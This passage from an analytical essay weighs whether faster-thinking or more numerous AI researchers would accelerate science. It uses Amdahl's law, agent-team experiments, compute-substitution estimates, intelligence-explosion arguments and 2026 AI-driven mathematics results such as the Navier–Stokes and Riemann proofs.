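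Liang argues that the chain is serial because each breakthrough depends on understanding the last one. This is close to Yudkowsky's starting premise, and it leaves open how many chains researchers can pursue at once. Liang also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if parallelism helped, AI companies would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems. This is suggestive, but coordination costs could explain equally well why companies haven't done so.

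Liang writes that the paper would be proved wrong if AI agents could learn enough during a task to shrink the share of novel decisions, because human effort would then no longer grow in proportion to the task. Liang also concedes that agents might explore on their own in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the results.

### One mind against many

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars and another master advised them, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

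Yudkowsky used the game to argue that human minds combine badly, since thousands of people together had failed to beat one, though he acknowledged that the team played far better than its best member would have alone. A later footnote adds that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game, which gave him access to their analysis without giving them access to his. Yudkowsky wrote that this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". In any case, the game is mainly evidence about coordination, because thousands of people can examine different continuations of a chess position at the same time.

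Experiments with AI agents allow better comparisons, because researchers can give the same model the same task with and without teammates. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each about the same total computation.

On a financial analysis task, a team of agents with a coordinator scored 63% on average, compared with 35% for a single agent, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could study company filings while others looked at news or operations. On PlanCraft, a crafting game where each action depends on the current state, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. The teams invented separate jobs, such as looking up a recipe and checking the inventory, for a task that one agent could finish in a few moves. Kim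 and colleagues rated the two tasks as almost equally complex, so the difference seems to come from how well each task divides. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

These results fit the idea that sequential work resists division, but they don't measure Amdahl's speed-up. Each member of a team had fewer turns than the single agent, so the experiment tested how best to use a fixed budget, not whether the work would finish sooner with a larger one. The teams also had at most four agents and used models from 2025.

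Even the apparent successes of agent teams may have little to do with teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found that many compared a team with one attempt by a single agent. A team makes many more attempts, so it might do better for that reason alone. Teams were about 4 percentage points less accurate on average than single agents that also made repeated attempts or used a matched budget.

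In one of the nine studies, a single attempt was right 67% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote over five separate answers 74.7%. An AI system can produce the five answers at the same time, so the vote's gain comes from parallel work without any communication. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that when every agent starts with the same evidence, discussion can't add information about the answer, although it can still help a limited model process what it has. Discussion may add more in research, since scientists often hold different evidence.

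### A formal proof by dozens of agents

AI agents have worked together on a much larger scale in formalization, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude took eleven days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Humans occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build the software that organized the work, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of about one every 32 seconds.

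The finished proof contains long chains of theorems that depend on one another, but the agents could avoid long waits for earlier proofs because the software kept a tree of mathematical statements and the links between them. Once someone has written down theorem A precisely, one agent can prove A while another assumes it and proves B. The proof of B is only complete when A's is, but the work can happen in either order. In Trammell's terms, software like this raises P. If A turns out to be false, though, the agents may have to redo everything that relied on it.

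The agents also had a route to follow. Anthropic notes that the main milestones in its plan closely follow Wiles's original proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Finding a new proof is probably harder to divide, because nobody has a reliable list of intermediate statements to hand out, and some of the plausible ones will be false or useless. Even for formalization, we can't calculate p from the eleven days, because we don't have a single agent's time on the same proof for comparison.

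Discovery doesn't always follow logical order. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from an unproved conjecture about elliptic curves. About eight years later, Andrew Wiles proved enough of that conjecture to complete the proof. The theorem depends on both results, but Ribet didn't need to wait for Wiles. Wiles, however, only began working on the problem in earnest after he heard about Ribet's result.

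## Whether faster thinking would speed up science

If discoveries have to come one after another, faster minds can make them sooner, but adding more minds may not speed them up. The research equation can give a rough estimate of this difference.

### A hundredfold increase in speed or numbers

Adding researchers raises S, so the duplication parameter λ discounts their contribution. But if everyone in a field thought a hundred times as fast, and their experiments also ran a hundred times as fast, the same number of researchers would do a century of research in one calendar year. λ wouldn't reduce this gain, because the work wouldn't be divided among more people.

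For a fixed number of researchers, the research equation has an exact solution:

A^β = A₀^β·(1 + β·g₀·m·t)

A₀ is the starting level of technology, g₀ the starting growth rate, t the time in years, and m the multiplier on progress. Hundredfold speed makes m equal to 100, while a hundredfold increase in researchers makes it 100^λ. If growth starts at 1% a year, the two pairs of values that fit the same history give very different results:

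| Growth in technology over one year | λ = 1, β = 4 | λ = 0.25, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 1% |
| 100 times as many researchers | 50% | 3% |
| 100 times the speed | 50% | 100% |

An ordinary century of 1% annual growth multiplies technology by 2.7, more than any of these fast years does. The number of researchers grows by 4% a year over that century, ending about fifty times larger, but stays constant during the fast year. To match the century's progress in one year, researchers would need to work about 170 times as fast if β is 1, and about 1,300 times as fast if β is 4.

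Diminishing returns shrink the gain from faster thinking but don't remove it. Faster thinking beats adding scientists only if λ is below 1, and the reason λ is low also matters. If extra scientists add little because funders and journals are slow, scientists who think faster would still have to wait for both.

### Diminishing returns and the intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would need rapid growth to continue for a long time, and that diminishing returns make this unlikely. One of his examples of diminishing returns is the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law.

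The best reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but growth depends on whether they get harder faster than the researchers improve. Suppose AI does all the research. If better technology multiplies the number of AI researchers and nothing else limits them, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. If better technology multiplies their speed instead, and experiments keep up, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β), so growth accelerates whenever β is below 1.

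Moore's law easily meets both conditions, because β was only about a fifth of λ. If each doubling of density had also doubled the researchers' speed, that would have more than offset the extra research needed for the next doubling. For the wider economy, with λ = 0.25 and β = 1, faster researchers would only hold growth steady at its higher starting rate, and with β = 4 growth would slow down. If those values are realistic, Thorstad is probably right to doubt an explosion across the whole economy, but his argument is weaker for a technology like chips or AI software.

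He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back a process even when everything else improves. The calculations so far avoid this problem by assuming that experiments speed up along with thought.

### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky's main evidence that thought limits most research is that most laboratories leave their instruments idle overnight. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. He concedes that doubling the speed of all astronomers might not speed up astronomy, because they would still have to wait for telescope time.

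Laboratories' idle nights are evidence that somewhat faster researchers would help, but not evidence for a thousandfold speedup. A laboratory open for 40 of the week's 168 hours could use its instruments about four times as much. Beyond that, researchers would have to wait for the instruments even if they never slept.

Experiments may also continue while a laboratory is closed. If a bacterial culture takes sixteen hours to grow, a biologist who stays up all night still can't read the result until morning. And much of researchers' daytime work is manual, such as preparing samples or looking after animals, and faster thinking alone wouldn't speed it up.

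Yudkowsky argues that nobody has had much reason to build extremely fast instruments, because slow human brains would still slow the research down. If researchers became much faster, investment would move to whatever they were waiting for. But he also points out that building new equipment takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. He compares this delay to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, which kept its reaction slow enough to control.

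Yudkowsky also thought a very capable mind might learn a lot from existing data. If AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, he expected molecular nanotechnology (machines built with atomic precision) to follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, after training on more than 100,000 experimentally determined structures. It replaced much laboratory work, but the nanotechnology hasn't followed. Yudkowsky was imagining a superintelligence taking the next step, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that solving one cognitive problem can leave a lot of slow practical work.

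### How much of AI research is thinking

The instruments of AI research are mostly computers, and companies try to keep their chips busy around the clock. By Yudkowsky's test, the field therefore looks more like astronomy than like a laboratory that closes at night. He still expected large gains from faster researchers. In his 2017 reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, he imagined AI researchers thinking 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. They would have to run smaller experiments to get results sooner, and he guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast.

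By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold gain from 1,000-fold speed means that faster thinking leaves about 2% of the work untouched. Even infinitely fast thought would then speed up progress only about 53 times. A small remainder like this makes a big difference to the earlier calculation:

| Share of work that thinking speed doesn't affect | Overall speedup from 100-fold thinking speed | One year's growth, λ = 1, β = 4 | One year's growth, λ = 0.25, β = 1 |
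|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 2% | 34 | 24% | 34% |
| 5% | 17 | 14% | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% | 9% |

With a remainder of 10%, it hardly matters which pair of values is right, because experiments limit progress much more than diminishing returns do. But growth of 8% or 9% would still be far above the ordinary 1%.

Yudkowsky also guessed that making processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up AI research by at most a factor of five. If the true figure is close to five, about 80% of the work consists of waiting for computers, which doesn't fit with 98% of it being thought. The two guesses are compatible only if researchers can substitute thinking and computing for each other, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

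Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on people and half on chips, and its supply of thought rises 1,000-fold while its chips stay the same. Its effective research effort would rise about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, 32-fold if σ is 1, and less than twofold if σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, the standard formula is the same as Amdahl's law.

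*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ, which measures how easily thought can replace computing power, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It examines how the companies' computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The baseline estimate is 2.58, which means that thought can readily replace computing power. A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of their company's largest models, which keep getting bigger. This version's estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments. In the paper's model, if σ is below 1, better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion unless ideas get easier to find as they accumulate.

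The study can't settle which version is right. It has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess much of the data. They took a report that OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was a third of its training computing and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem for the second version. The baseline estimate is also less secure than they suggest. When they calculated computing prices differently, it fell below the crucial value of 1, to 0.89.

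*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by the AI forecasters Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), compares three hypothetical companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than today's median researcher, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 employees, all as good as today's best, who think fast enough to do fifty years of work in one year.

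SlowCorp would presumably get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would be at least ten times as productive. They argue that AutomatedCorp should then be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and their best guess is twenty times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much less productive than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp barely more productive, needs to explain why today's researchers happen to work at the speed where going faster stops helping.

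One possible explanation is that companies choose their mix of people and chips to suit current conditions. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much hardly helps. They doubt this effect matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, and no narrow range of inputs seems special. But companies had years to adapt their methods to that growth, so a sudden jump in thinking speed might be less useful at first.

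The twentyfold guess also includes the effect of AutomatedCorp having more and better researchers. If its employees are 50 times as fast and its progress is 20 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that 3% to 5% of the work is unaffected, depending on how much the extra numbers and ability help. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in the 50-fold speed.

### Mathematics as a test case

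Yudkowsky gave theoretical mathematics as his example of a field limited only by thinking speed. If faster thought can transform any science, it should transform this one first, and mathematics has changed dramatically in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the sequence of events. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, and in October it released more than 700 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

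Few people expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in July a forecasting site still projected a proof in the 2040s. But the results support the argument for speed only if AI systems succeeded by working through long chains of thought quickly. They may instead have succeeded by making a huge number of attempts, or by having better ideas than people do.

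An earlier result hints that longer reasoning helps. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from the 41.6% proved before. Claude first tried 650 ideas without success. A staff member asked it to try again, and about 60 agents found the proof after working in much greater depth for a day and a half. However, these agents also worked in parallel, and the key step combined results from several earlier papers, so broad knowledge of the literature probably helped too.

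For Navier–Stokes, all three explanations have some support. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI reports that a group of roughly 10,000 agents found the solution about 88 hours after the effort began. The agents used a model significantly more capable than the company's best public one, and OpenAI upgraded them to an even better version partway through. Different groups tried different approaches. But the work also had a clear sequence. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It also passed each group's best insights to the others.

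Less is known about the Riemann proof. In Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the advances covers 41 days, starting with a result OpenAI announced on October 6. If each advance relied on the ones before, AI moved quickly through a series of dependent discoveries. But Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing power he used. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of the work happened in parallel.

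A better test would give the same model the same total computing, split once into a few long attempts and once into many short ones. Another would give the same task to a weaker but faster model. Neither company's announcement describes such a comparison.

### How fast AI systems think now

OpenAI's figures give a rough estimate of how fast the agents thought. Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 of them worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 13 million tokens, or about 40 a second, which is about twelve times as fast as a person talks.

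This estimate also puts a rough limit on the serial depth of the work. A chain of thought can pass from one agent to another, but it can't grow faster than agents can write. At the average speed, the longest possible chain was about 13 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the total. A person talking for forty hours a week would take about half a year to say that much. The agents' advantage in numbers was therefore far greater than their advantage in speed.

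The comparison with speech is rough, because people don't think in complete sentences and a token of mathematics may contain more or less thought than a spoken word. Average output can also understate how fast a model writes. In the August work on the zeta function, Claude produced 31 million tokens, or about 4 a second for each of the 60 agents if they all ran for the whole day and a half. They probably didn't, and some of the time would have gone on thousands of numerical checks, so even in mathematics an AI system may spend part of its time waiting for computations to finish.

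### From mathematics to other sciences

Mathematicians can also test their ideas unusually quickly. OpenAI needed only 17 hours to turn its Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, and independent groups confirmed the Riemann proof within a day, while drug trials have no equivalent shortcut. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including the improvement of AI itself. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Even if it does, some definite tests are slow, such as the training runs that AI researchers use to test their ideas.

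The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of computer code, which no human has read in full. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Human mathematicians who want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere will have to wait until someone has extracted them, which is a new kind of delay for mathematics. AI systems may be able to build on the proof sooner, in which case the delay would slow human understanding more than further discoveries.
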